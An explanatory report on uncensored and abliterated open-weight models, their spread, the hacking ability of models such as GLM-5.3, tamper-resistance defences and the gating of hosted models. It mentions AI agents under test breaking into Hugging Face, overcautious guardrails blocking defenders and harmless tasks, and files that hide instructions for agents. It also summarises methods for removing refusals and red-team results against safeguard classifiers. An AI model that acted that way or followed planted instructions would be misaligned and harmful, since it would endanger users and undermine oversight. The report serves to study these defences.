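*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced which models and datasets each model came from and identified 11,598 uncensored models among more than 700,000, or about 1.7%. The count includes any model without proper safeguards, even those that never had any. The most popular, with about 20 million downloads, was a base model from the French company Mistral. Only 548 of the 11,598 were made by abliteration.

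| Count | Period | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Publishers' tags | Over 6,500 models |
| Garcia and colleagues | January 2024 to March 2026 | Keyword search, sorted by GPT-5 | 12,360 repositories, including 3,471 original models |
| Lin and colleagues | March 2022 to March 2025 | Links between models and datasets | 11,598 models, some of which never had guardrails |

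Download counts are an even less reliable guide to use, because one person can download many models and an automated system can fetch the same file repeatedly. The security company ThreatDown found more than 6,000 models whose publishers had labelled them as free of guardrails, and counted 22 million downloads in 30 days, or about 3,700 per model. In the earlier census, the average was 15,461 downloads per model, but the ten most popular models accounted for nearly half of the total.

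The number of unlocked models has grown quickly. Hugging Face listed about 600 abliterated models in 2024 and more than 6,000 in 2026, according to WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. Heretic, released in late 2025, explains part of the increase. Garcia and colleagues found that people published about 89 original unlocked models a month in the 22 months before Heretic's release and about 338 a month afterwards.

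### Who sells them, and what Hugging Face removes

Some companies charge for unlocked models. *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month* (Mills, 2026) reports that a start-up called Abliteration.ai launched a service in September 2026 that costs from $20 a month and includes an altered version of GLM-5.3, a powerful model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Mills also describes a test in which the Financial Times and the AI safety group Alice stripped safeguards from major models in under ten minutes. He says the testers used the service, but the test took place in May, before the launch, so it is better evidence of how fast the technique works than of what the service does.

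Customers of hosted services mainly pay for convenience, since they could download unlocked models for free. The largest models need expensive hardware, which a hosted service supplies. Hosting also lets the seller watch for misuse. Abliteration.ai offers audit logs and content-blocking rules, but customers set the rules themselves.

Businesses and hobbyists also supply each other. Venice.ai, a company that sells access to many AI models, commissioned an unlocked version of a Mistral model from an established hobbyist developer. Other people then published 73 repackaged copies of it on Hugging Face.

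Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Removing a model's refusals does not necessarily break this rule, which concerns what the model is for. In early October 2026 the site took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber operations. In November, Stokel-Walker found that the same publisher still offered an unrestricted version of Kimi K3.1, another Chinese open-weight model, and another unlocked GLM-5.3 with a similar name that did not mention attacks. Other publishers openly marketed models for attacks, and one claimed to have tested its model by having it generate working ransomware. Hugging Face did not explain why it had removed one model and left the others.

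A publisher can apparently avoid a rule about a model's purpose by giving the model a different name. A ban on all unlocked models would be easier to apply, but it would also cover models that people use for fiction or research. Removing an original does little once others have copied it. Garcia and colleagues found 2.4 compressed copies for every original, some of them on other sites.

The supply of unlocked models may be most concentrated among the people who repackage them, since three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies. Hugging Face has since removed one of the three, which had published 936 copies. Closing all three would make unlocked models less convenient for a while, but the compression tools are public, so someone else could take over the work.

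### What GLM-5.3 can do

Removing a model's refusals doesn't make it more capable, and many unlocked models are small. About 41% of those in Garcia and colleagues' collection have between 3 and 8 billion weights, a size that runs on a laptop. Some unlocked models also still refuse some requests. When Lin and colleagues put 55 harmful requests to each of 84 uncensored models, the models answered 69% without refusing, compared with 23% for a group of ordinary models.

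GLM-5.3 is much more capable. Z.ai had trained it to find security flaws, and in August 2026 delayed the release of its weights by two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In September, Anthropic published tests comparing the released model with Claude Mythos Preview, which it had withheld from the public because of that model's hacking ability.

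*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports a test using known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. GLM-5.3 built a complete working attack in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On a harder test, which required taking full control of a program, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% of tasks and Mythos Preview in 6%. Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.2, scored zero.

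Those tests gave the model targets in an isolated environment. In a more open-ended trial, an Anthropic researcher had GLM-5.3 work for a day on a copy of a popular browser, with less than an hour of human attention. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

GLM-5.3's safeguards did little to restrain this ability. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's own models with their safeguards on. After the researchers spent about $1,200 to remove GLM-5.3's refusals altogether, it complied with every harmful request in a separate set of tests.

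The 12% and full-compliance results come from different tests, so they don't show how often the altered model can build an exploit. A large loss of skill seems unlikely, though, since Halloran found that direction removal left other models slightly more useful for cyberattacks. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the comparison because it sells hosted models that compete with open ones, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had already judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

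### How far open models trail closed ones

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open models trail closed ones by finding which earlier closed models an open model could match. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, it performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In longer simulated attacks on computer networks, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, released less than seven months before GLM-5.2. AISI therefore put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

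One of the simulated attacks had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The networks had no active defenders, so success there does not prove a model could break into a well-guarded company. But AISI did not try to get the best out of the open models, so they may be stronger than its results suggest. They were also cheaper. A long run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with either Opus model.

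AISI cautioned that its results did not predict whether open models would match Mythos Preview, which had made one of the largest jumps the institute had seen. A test of another open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, at first suggested that they might not. Kimi K3 could not use any of 41 browser flaws to run code of its choosing, while the best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so with an average of 20. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* treats this as a sign that the alarm may be greater than the threat warrants.

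Anthropic's results weaken that argument. If GLM-5.3 is close to Mythos Preview, an open model caught up in less than five months, which fits AISI's estimate. Closed models had improved by then. Baptista and Chen report that in Z.ai's own tests of exploit building, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. These scores seem to include credit for partial progress, so they are not comparable with the 12%.

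### Models that refuse little as released

Attackers do not always need an unlocked model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tested the model with its refusals intact. The model refused most of 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose, even when testers added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused any of ten exploit-building tasks that stated no such purpose. AISI's testers had a similar experience with open models. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, they got past the refusal by asking again.

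GLM-5.2 therefore seems to react more to a stated bad intention than to the work itself, and an attacker can leave the intention out. Users of Russian-language hacking forums reported that posing as someone defending a company was enough, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*. A count of unlocked models misses this kind of access because GLM-5.2 has no "uncensored" tag.

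### Should people be able to download them?

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, calls refusals "censorship" and says that removing them merely "turns a model into an answering machine". He also says most of the demand comes from legitimate research (何, 2026, *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*). Nobody has measured this, but Garcia and colleagues examined 1,643 applications built on unlocked models. Their AI classifier judged 25% explicitly malicious and the rest ambiguous. Published applications may not be typical of private use.

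Security workers have a strong practical case for models that refuse less. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's security team tried to investigate with a leading American model, but its guardrails blocked the work. The team then switched to GLM-5.2, according to Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026). Hugging Face complained that the American models "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". *When guardrails go wrong*, a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, uses the incident to argue that open models help defenders.

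The incident is a reason to have capable open models with light guardrails, but not necessarily to publish unlocked ones, since Fortune describes the team as using GLM-5.2 itself. Closed developers could also give vetted defenders fewer restrictions, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5, but that only helps a team that has access before an emergency starts.

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that unlocked models help people investigate vulnerabilities but calls them "a natural magnet for the bad guys". He says determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but mass distribution gives unlocked models to everybody else. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits do not justify the risks, because nobody can control a model after its release. Andrew Arditi, whose research underlies abliteration, says he feels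 "a bit torn" and wants something between full developer control and no restrictions.

Woodward's distinction mattered more when removing a model's refusals took skill. Heretic now does it with one command, so a ready-made unlocked copy saves an attacker less effort than it once did. For the most capable models, the original release of the weights matters more than any later unlocking. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that criminals could transform their operations with capable models they run privately. That applies to GLM-5.2 with or without its refusals.

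### What harm has anyone traced to them?

The clearest evidence of harm concerns illegal content and small criminal services. Lin and colleagues found 52 web applications running on uncensored models. Some offered help with hacking and others sexual role-play, in some cases involving children. One role-play service reportedly had more than 14,000 active users. The researchers also found 32 listings related to uncensored models on three underground forums, where experienced users taught newcomers to build their own versions of commercial criminal chatbots.

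Unlocked models can also endanger the people who download them. In November 2026 a researcher found five Hugging Face repositories with malicious files, which had been downloaded 2,428 times. Two contained a program that lets an outsider control a Windows computer, and three contained hidden instructions for AI agents to fetch and run a script, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026). At least four of the five were advertised as uncensored or abliterated. Hugging Face disabled them all, but one file was still available on another site, Ollama, on 29 November. The number of computers infected is unknown.

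There is much less evidence of major cyberattacks. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert as saying that by 6 October, more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Jason Baker, a security consultant quoted by Axios in June, said that much of the AI-written attack code seen in real use was poor and that few criminals had the skill to use AI at scale.

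Lambert thinks the lack of attacks weakens the case for banning open models. It is evidence against predictions of immediate disaster, but a month is a short time for an attacker to plan and carry out an attack and for investigators to discover it and identify the tools used. An attacker who runs a model privately also leaves no account or conversation history with a provider, so investigators may find the damage without learning which model helped cause it.

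## Can an open-weight model be built so that its safeguards survive tampering?

Nobody can recall a model's weights once its developer has published them, so any lasting safeguard has to be in the weights themselves. **Tamper resistance** is how far a safeguard survives deliberate changes to a model's weights or internal activity. A developer can try to make the model's refusals hard to remove, or it can keep dangerous knowledge out of the model so that removing the refusals unlocks little. Hardened refusals have failed most outside tests. Knowledge that was kept out is harder to restore, but researchers have shown this mainly in small models and for subjects they could separate from the rest of the training data.

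### Rehearsing the attack during training

One way to harden refusals is to simulate an attack during training and adjust the model until the attack stops working. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) describes a well-known version called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR).

1. The developer copies the model's current weights and fine-tunes the copy on harmful examples for a few steps, as an attacker would.
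2. The developer measures how strongly the attacked copy prefers harmful answers to refusals.
3. The developer changes the original weights in whatever direction would have made the attacked copy prefer refusals.
4. In the same update, a penalty discourages the original from getting worse at harmless text or processing it differently from before.
5. The developer repeats this with new examples. Kuo and colleagues ran 750 rounds, with 4 to 16 simulated attack steps in each.

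The goal is a set of weights from which a fine-tuning attack makes little progress. But each simulated attack is short, so the method works only if the resistance carries over to longer or different kinds of attacks.

Another method, SEAM, prepares a model so that fine-tuning it on harmful examples also makes it worse at handling harmless text. Training reduces a model's error by moving its weights against the gradient, the direction in which the error rises fastest. Let **h** be the gradient for harmful examples and **b** the gradient for harmless ones. A small step of size η against **h** changes the error on harmless text by about −η(**h** · **b**). A developer using SEAM trains the model until **h** and **b** point in nearly opposite directions. **h** · **b** is then negative, so a small step of harmful fine-tuning increases the error on harmless text.

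For example, if **h** is (3, 4) and **b** is (−4, −3), then **h** · **b** is −24. A step of size 0.01 reduces the harmful error by about 0.25 and raises the harmless error by about 0.24. An attacker who keeps taking such steps should end up with a model that complies but is no longer very useful.

### What TamperBench measured

Such defences had been hard to compare because researchers tested them with different attacks and scored them differently. Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to put every model through the same attacks and scoring. They tested 21 models with up to about 8 billion weights against nine attacks, including fine-tuning on harmful or harmless data, training in other languages and disturbing the model's internal activity.

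For each attack on each model, an automatic search tried 40 combinations of settings. The researchers kept the most harmful result among those that lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by no more than 10%. Every model had at least one result above 0.74 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1.

That scale, StrongREJECT, uses an AI grader to judge whether an answer complies with a harmful request, and how specific and convincing it is. A score of 0.74 therefore doesn't mean that 74% of attacks succeeded, or that the instructions would work. The limit on lost ability helps exclude models that agree to everything but know little. When the researchers dropped the limit and looked only for the most harmful version of one model, Qwen3-8B, its general score fell from 59% to 18%.

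Five of the 21 were versions of a Llama model to which other researchers had added defences. The TAR version did best, with a worst score 0.12 below the undefended model's. But its general score was only about 0.18 before any attack, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Most of that loss came from wrong answers, and some came from answers in the wrong format.

An attacker would not need to know the best method in advance, because plain fine-tuning on harmful examples averaged 0.82, close to the 0.84 averaged by the most effective method, which trains the model on harmful requests phrased as jailbreaks. Larger model size did not protect against tampering either. In smaller trials, a model with 32 billion weights reached 0.88 and one with 70 billion reached 0.93.

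### Attacks that skip fine-tuning

TAR and SEAM defend against fine-tuning, but an attacker who only wants to remove refusals has other options. In May 2026 Kuo and colleagues tested both defences against abliteration and against prefilling, which supplies the first few words of a compliant answer.

They prepared 96 edited versions of each Llama model with 8 billion weights, one for each of three edit strengths at each of its 32 layers. The attack succeeded on a request if an AI judge rated any of the 96 versions' answers harmful. The table shows the attack's success rate on two standard sets of harmful requests, before and after abliteration.

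| Version of the model | BeaverTails requests | AdvBench requests |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 13% → 85% | 5% → 97% |
| With SEAM | 2% → 73% | 0% → 96% |
| With TAR | 5% → 26% | 4% → 62% |

Counting the best of 96 tries favours the attacker, partly because each extra try gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. But with only ten edits, which the researchers had chosen using separate requests, the attack still achieved 85% of the full success rate on average. Prefilling alone was much less effective against the 8-billion-weight models, although it worked better on smaller ones.

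TAR's advantage over SEAM is uncertain. In a separate experiment on the same Llama model, abliteration succeeded on 83% of BeaverTails requests despite TAR, far above the 26% in the table. TAR also lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test to 47.4%, compared with 68.0% with ordinary refusal training and 63.0% with SEAM.

Kuo and colleagues then added abliteration to the attacks the developer simulates during training. On a small Gemma model, this cut abliteration's success rate from 93% to 49%, but the model also began refusing 11% of harmless requests. When the researchers combined the new training with TAR on the Llama model, fine-tuning attacks succeeded 43% of the time and abliteration 67%. They concluded that robust safety will probably require removing the harmful knowledge itself.

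### Why thousands became several hundred

Developers of defences often report that their models withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. When other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best withstand only several hundred training steps, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026).

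Defences seem to fail mainly because their developers test them against a narrow range of attacks, often ones similar to those used in training. Changing the learning rate or the set of examples can then be enough for an attack to succeed. In TamperBench, researchers tuned a defence called Booster against a weak attack of at most 64 steps, with only 2% harmful data. On one model, Booster cut the harmfulness score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against a full-strength attack, every defence they had tuned this way still left a score of at least 0.82.

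Different units may also explain part of the gap. A training step processes a batch of examples, so 8,000 examples in batches of 16 amount to 500 steps. Steps are hard to compare because they vary in size. One step in a 2025 experiment on biology text covered about 30,000 tokens, while one in another experiment that year covered 260,000 tokens on the forbidden subject alone. A report that safeguards survived 1,000 steps means little without the batch size and the length of the examples.

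Nor would thousands of steps necessarily deter anyone. Casper and colleagues estimate that such an attack may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

### Leaving the knowledge out

A developer can avoid much of the contest between safeguards and tampering by removing dangerous material from the data before training starts. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* with biology material that could help someone make a biological weapon.

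Their two-stage filter first searched each document for words on a blocklist, which an AI model had compiled from about 24,000 biology papers. More than 90% of documents contained too few of these words to need further checks. A small classifier then checked the rest and discarded those it rated too close to the forbidden subject. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. In a stricter version, the researchers skipped the classifier and discarded every document the blocklist caught, about 8% of the total.

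The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered data. The models trained on filtered data did much worse on questions about the biology that had been filtered out, but showed no noticeable loss in unrelated subjects. The biology questions covered harmless facts that stand in for dangerous ones. The researchers also removed questions that a model could answer by guesswork, because always choosing the longest of the four answers had scored 46% on the original test.

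The researchers attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the missing subject for 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens. The filtered models still resisted substantially, and their resistance lasted more than ten times as long as that of defences added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid one of those defences but restored none of the filtered models' missing knowledge.

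These results again come from the people who built the defence, and a different experiment gives a lower figure. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), a strictly filtered model caught up with an unfiltered one after training on 92 million tokens about the withheld subject. The experiments used different models and measures of knowledge, so the figures don't contradict each other, but the gap makes 300 million tokens a poor general estimate.

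Anyone with enough of the withheld text can presumably always teach it to the model. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes models that work with proteins instead of words. Filtering virus data out of the pretraining data made one of the models worse at predicting lab test results for viral proteins. Fine-tuning on a mixture of viral and other data closed part of the gap, and further training on all the withheld data left no measurable gap.

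In practice, the protection therefore depends on how hard it is to get the missing text. The 10,000-step attack in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two high-end processors. At a rental price of $3 an hour each, that would cost around $100, which would stop almost nobody. Collecting hundreds of millions of tokens of suitable text might stop a novice, but the attack used a collection that other researchers could apply to download.

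Developers may be able to raise the amount of text an attacker needs to teach a model a filtered subject. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tested this with medicine. They trained models on filtered text while regularly adjusting the weights to make the models worse at predicting medical text. An attacker then needed more than 20 times as much medical text as with filtering alone to bring a model with 1 billion weights up to the level of an unfiltered one. The paper came out in November 2026, so other researchers have had little time to attack the method.

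### What filtering does not stop

A model that never learned a subject can still answer questions about it using text in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models answered well. Someone could exploit this by connecting a filtered model to a search engine.

The researchers reduced the problem by adding **circuit breaking**, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of harmful text. The model then struggled to use the passage. But none of their defences, alone or combined, withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

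O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the search engine could also read the passage without the model. That limits the danger when the text is easy to find and understand, but less so if a novice needs the model to explain the text or choose the right sources. Human experts search their own field better than novices do, so a model without background knowledge may also search worse. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

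Casper and colleagues, some of whom also worked on *Deep Ignorance*, say that filtering has worked best on whole areas of science and less well on narrow topics or tendencies such as toxic language. Hacking is a particularly awkward subject to filter because the same knowledge helps people attack software and repair it.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot tried to limit the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading open-weight model. The model had become better at exploiting software flaws as Moonshot trained it further, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in a late stage of general training and to security tasks in **reinforcement learning**, where a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. It removed both and kept the general programming tasks (Maier 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

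Moonshot then compared the model with a version trained without these cuts. Each model had three attempts to exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the core of the Linux operating system. They received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had to make the program run code of their choosing.

| Model | Exploit tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
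| K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. Moonshot's new model is therefore still far better at this task than its old one, Kimi K3, which was already fairly capable. TechInformed reported that K3 had reached step 17 on average in a simulated network attack run by official testers.

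Two things probably limited the effect. In its launch post on the Kimi website, Moonshot describes K3.1 Pro as "a post-trained version of Kimi K3", so the model presumably kept whatever K3 had learned about security in its original training. Moonshot also deliberately kept the model's general programming skill, which helps a model find and exploit flaws.

Moonshot said it did not want an open release to push the limits of what freely available models can do, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The DeepSeek result suggests that it succeeded on this test, since attackers already had access to a slightly stronger open model. But the figures all come from Moonshot's in-house test and describe the model before any tampering, so they don't show how much fine-tuning an attacker would need to recover the lost 9.5 points.

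Even so, few developers publish test results for a model both with and without a safeguard. Without the 90.5% figure, outsiders would know that Moonshot had removed hacking data but not how little difference it made.

### Erasing knowledge after training

Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so developers would prefer to delete dangerous knowledge from a finished one. **Unlearning** methods attempt this, usually by training the model to perform badly on the forbidden subject while a second objective preserves its performance on everything else. Circuit breaking works similarly.

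Tests suggest that unlearning mostly hides the knowledge. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, a model treated with an unlearning method called RMU returned to the level of an untreated model within 50 steps of fine-tuning, or 13 million tokens. The strictly filtered model needed 350 steps. Casper and colleagues report that outsiders have consistently undone leading unlearning methods within dozens of steps.

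In *Deep Ignorance*, fine-tuning on general Wikipedia articles restored knowledge of the forbidden biology in models protected only by circuit breaking, but taught the filtered models nothing measurable about it. The knowledge must therefore have survived in the circuit-broken models' weights. Quick recovery alone is weaker evidence of this, because the fine-tuning text could have taught the subject from scratch.

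O'Brien and colleagues also tried to teach a model false biology. They had an AI model rewrite the forbidden papers with errors and mixed the results into the last part of training. This gave no clear benefit over filtering alone, and fine-tuning on the false papers often raised the filtered models' test scores. The researchers suspect that even wrong text made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better.

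*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) concludes from earlier work that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a base model has it. It cites a possible workaround, which is to apply unlearning to one model and then train a new one from scratch to imitate it. The new model copies the treated model's behaviour without inheriting the weights that still hold the knowledge. However, this requires a second round of training, which removes much of the reason for choosing unlearning over filtering.

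### Attacking the model before release

No current safeguard reliably survives tampering, so a developer needs to know what its model could do afterwards. OpenAI investigated this before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with expert staff, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

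Researchers first rewarded the larger gpt-oss model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained one version on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on 264 hacking puzzles.

The testers compared gpt-oss with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" level of danger. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The biology version of gpt-oss improved considerably, partly because it no longer refused. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and trailed it on the other three. Practice at hacking barely improved gpt-oss's results. In simulated networks, gpt-oss and o3 both failed every task unless the testers gave them hints.

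In OpenAI's test, the hacking failures came mostly from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and clumsy use of tools, so better general training could remove them without any further work on hacking. One safeguard had also done little. OpenAI had roughly halved several sets of biology data in the model's early training, yet gpt-oss was about as good at biology as a comparable OpenAI model trained on all of the data. Half the data was apparently enough to reach that level, whereas the filter in *Deep Ignorance* had tried to remove nearly everything on its subject.

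OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety group concluded that the attacked model did not reach the High level. OpenAI was judging its own product, although an outside organisation, SecureBio, helped run some of the biology tests and found that the attacked model performed about as well as o3.

A test like this can more easily prove that a model is dangerous than prove that it is safe, because a later attacker may do better. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and their tools simple, and that restoring the biology documents they had filtered out might have strengthened the model further. The published weights also stay the same while attackers' tools and data improve.

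Their second argument for release was that gpt-oss added little to what other open models could already do. This is reasonable for one release but, as they recognise, risky as a general rule. If each new model raised the best available score by 3%, ten releases would raise it by 34%.

Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported fine-tuning it for harm before release. The closest equivalent in 2026 is Anthropic's test of GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed, but Anthropic is a competitor and ran the test when anyone could already download the weights. Z.ai, the model's developer, could have run the same test before release, when it could still have kept the weights private.

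## Do the gates hold when the maker keeps the model on its own servers?

A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own servers prevents outsiders from retraining the model or editing out its refusals, the two easiest attacks on its guardrails, and can filter whatever they send. In 2026 these protections made Anthropic's most heavily guarded model much harder to misuse than its earlier ones, although skilled testers got partly past the safeguards within hours. Hosting protects much less when the company leaves another route to the model unrestricted, as happened with Grok's image editing, or lets customers fine-tune the model.

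### One model under two names

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released a single model as two products with identical weights. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, while Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of organisations that defend software and infrastructure, through the Project Glasswing programme. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the same model with the safeguards lifted in some areas.

One of the company's tests shows how much ability the safeguards hold back. Testers gave models known flaws in an old version of Firefox, with some of the browser's defences removed, and asked for a working attack. Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of 250 attempts, compared with 8.8% for Claude Opus 4.8, the next most capable model on general sale.

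Fable 5's extra gates cover cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and **distillation** (collecting a model's answers to train a competing one). They also limit help with building advanced AI models. Etay Maor, a security executive quoted in SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*, says such protections are "not the same thing as removing the capability itself" and calls them speed bumps.

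The arrangement also depends on nobody stealing the weights. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that a sophisticated, well-funded state could have a significant chance of reaching Mythos 5's biology capabilities without the safeguards if it made a determined attempt. A thief would still face the refusals trained into the model, but not the classifiers that run beside it.

### How a request gets blocked

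Fable 5's cybersecurity gate works in stages, according to the system card, the long technical report that Anthropic published with the model.

1. A **probe**, a small detector, reads the model's internal activity during every conversation and looks for signs of hacking.
2. If the probe flags a conversation, a separate language model examines it. The system combines the two verdicts and decides whether to block.
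3. In Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 then answers instead, and the app tells the user. Software developers who connect to Fable 5 directly get a refusal with a reason, unless they have arranged for another model to take over.

The probe goes first, presumably because it takes less computation than having a second language model read every message. Anthropic trained the classifier on examples of forbidden exchanges and on jailbreak attempts that its own automated attackers generated. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model takes many steps by itself, because those would let someone misuse the model on a large scale.

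The gate keeps checking as a conversation develops. In 410 trial runs that asked for attacks on the Chrome browser's code engine, it flagged 407, after an average of 27 exchanges. It let some early steps through and acted once the purpose became clearer. A gate that checked only the opening message would be easier to get past with an innocent start.

Someone who triggers the gate still gets a capable assistant, Opus 4.8, which is a weaker model behind a weaker gate. CyberScoop notes that it offers impressive, though not unique, help with security work that could serve attackers or defenders. In one of Anthropic's tests, an automated attacker got it to complete 57% of a set of mostly simple hacking tasks. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) therefore goes too far in reporting that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. Moving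 blocked users to Opus 4.8 fits Anthropic's aim of withholding what people cannot get elsewhere.

### What a wide margin costs

A classifier has to draw a line somewhere between harmful and harmless requests. According to SecurityBrief UK, Anthropic divides security work into four groups. Prohibited uses include ransomware and stealing data. High-risk dual uses, such as writing exploits or testing a network by breaking into it, can help attackers or defenders. The other groups are low-risk dual use and benign use. For the public, Fable 5 blocks prohibited and high-risk dual uses.

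Anthropic also blocks some requests that are probably harmless but resemble harmful ones. It calls this a safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A jailbreak that gets slightly past the block may then unlock only the harmless requests within that margin.

The drawback is many false alarms. Suppose, for example, that 100 of 100,000 sessions are harmful, and a classifier gives each session a danger score from 0 to 1.

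| Block sessions scoring at least | Harmful sessions blocked | Harmless sessions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90 of 100 | 500 |
| 0.2 | 99 of 100 | 4,000 |

Lowering the threshold blocks nine more harmful sessions and 3,500 more harmless ones. About 98% of the blocked sessions are now harmless. A developer might still accept this if a single harmful session could do great damage and most blocked users get a good answer from the fallback model.

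At launch, Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Most sessions have nothing to do with security, so the average is a poor measure of how often the safeguards trigger for people who work in it. Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM, complained that Fable 5 rejected even "innocuous tasks like reading a blog post". Matt Suiche, another security veteran, said asking for secure code set off the safeguards, according to SC Media.

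Other users may notice only that the model seems worse. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that in July many people thought Fable 5 had become less capable, until an outside tester found that the weights had not changed and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. Anthropic published a measure of this loss when it released Fable 5.1 in September. The public version scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of work done through typed computer commands. paddo says the lost points came from tasks that did not involve hacking.

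The fallback can even make a user less safe. AI agents sometimes encounter instructions hidden in a file or web page to take control of them. In one set of Anthropic's tests on Fable 5.1, every successful attack of this kind was against the fallback model, which is more vulnerable to them.

### What the testers managed

Anthropic announced at launch that outsiders had spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak without finding one, but the system card's account is more complicated.

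| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts | No universal jailbreak; two that worked on a single task |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5's final safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions, then some multi-step tasks |
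| Trajectory Labs | Mainly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days adapting one attack, about five trying another | One Firefox exploit and some simpler tasks |
| 10a Labs | Mainly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours | No success |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 exchanges per task | 5% of tasks completed |

The 1,000 hours are an estimate, and participants spent them attacking Opus 4.8, not Fable 5. The classifier was the same, but the probe was different, trained to read Opus 4.8's internal activity. If the estimate is right, attempts averaged 36 seconds, so many were probably quick. A real attacker might also fully automate the attacks or return to an earlier point in the conversation after a block, which participants could not do.

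The private contest tested Fable 5 itself, but its 2,000 failed attempts do not rule out a small chance of success per attempt. If each attempt had an independent 0.15% chance of success, there would still be about a 5% chance that all 2,000 would fail. An attacker who made 1,000 attempts at those odds would have about a 78% chance of getting through at least once.

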